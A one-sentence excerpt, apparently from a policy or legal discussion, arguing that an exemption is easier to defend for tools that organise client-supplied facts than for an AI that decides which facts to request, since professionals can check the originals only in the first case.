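The exemption is easiest to defend for tools that organise facts the client has already supplied, because the professional can check the originals, and much harder to defend for an AI that chooses which facts to ask for.
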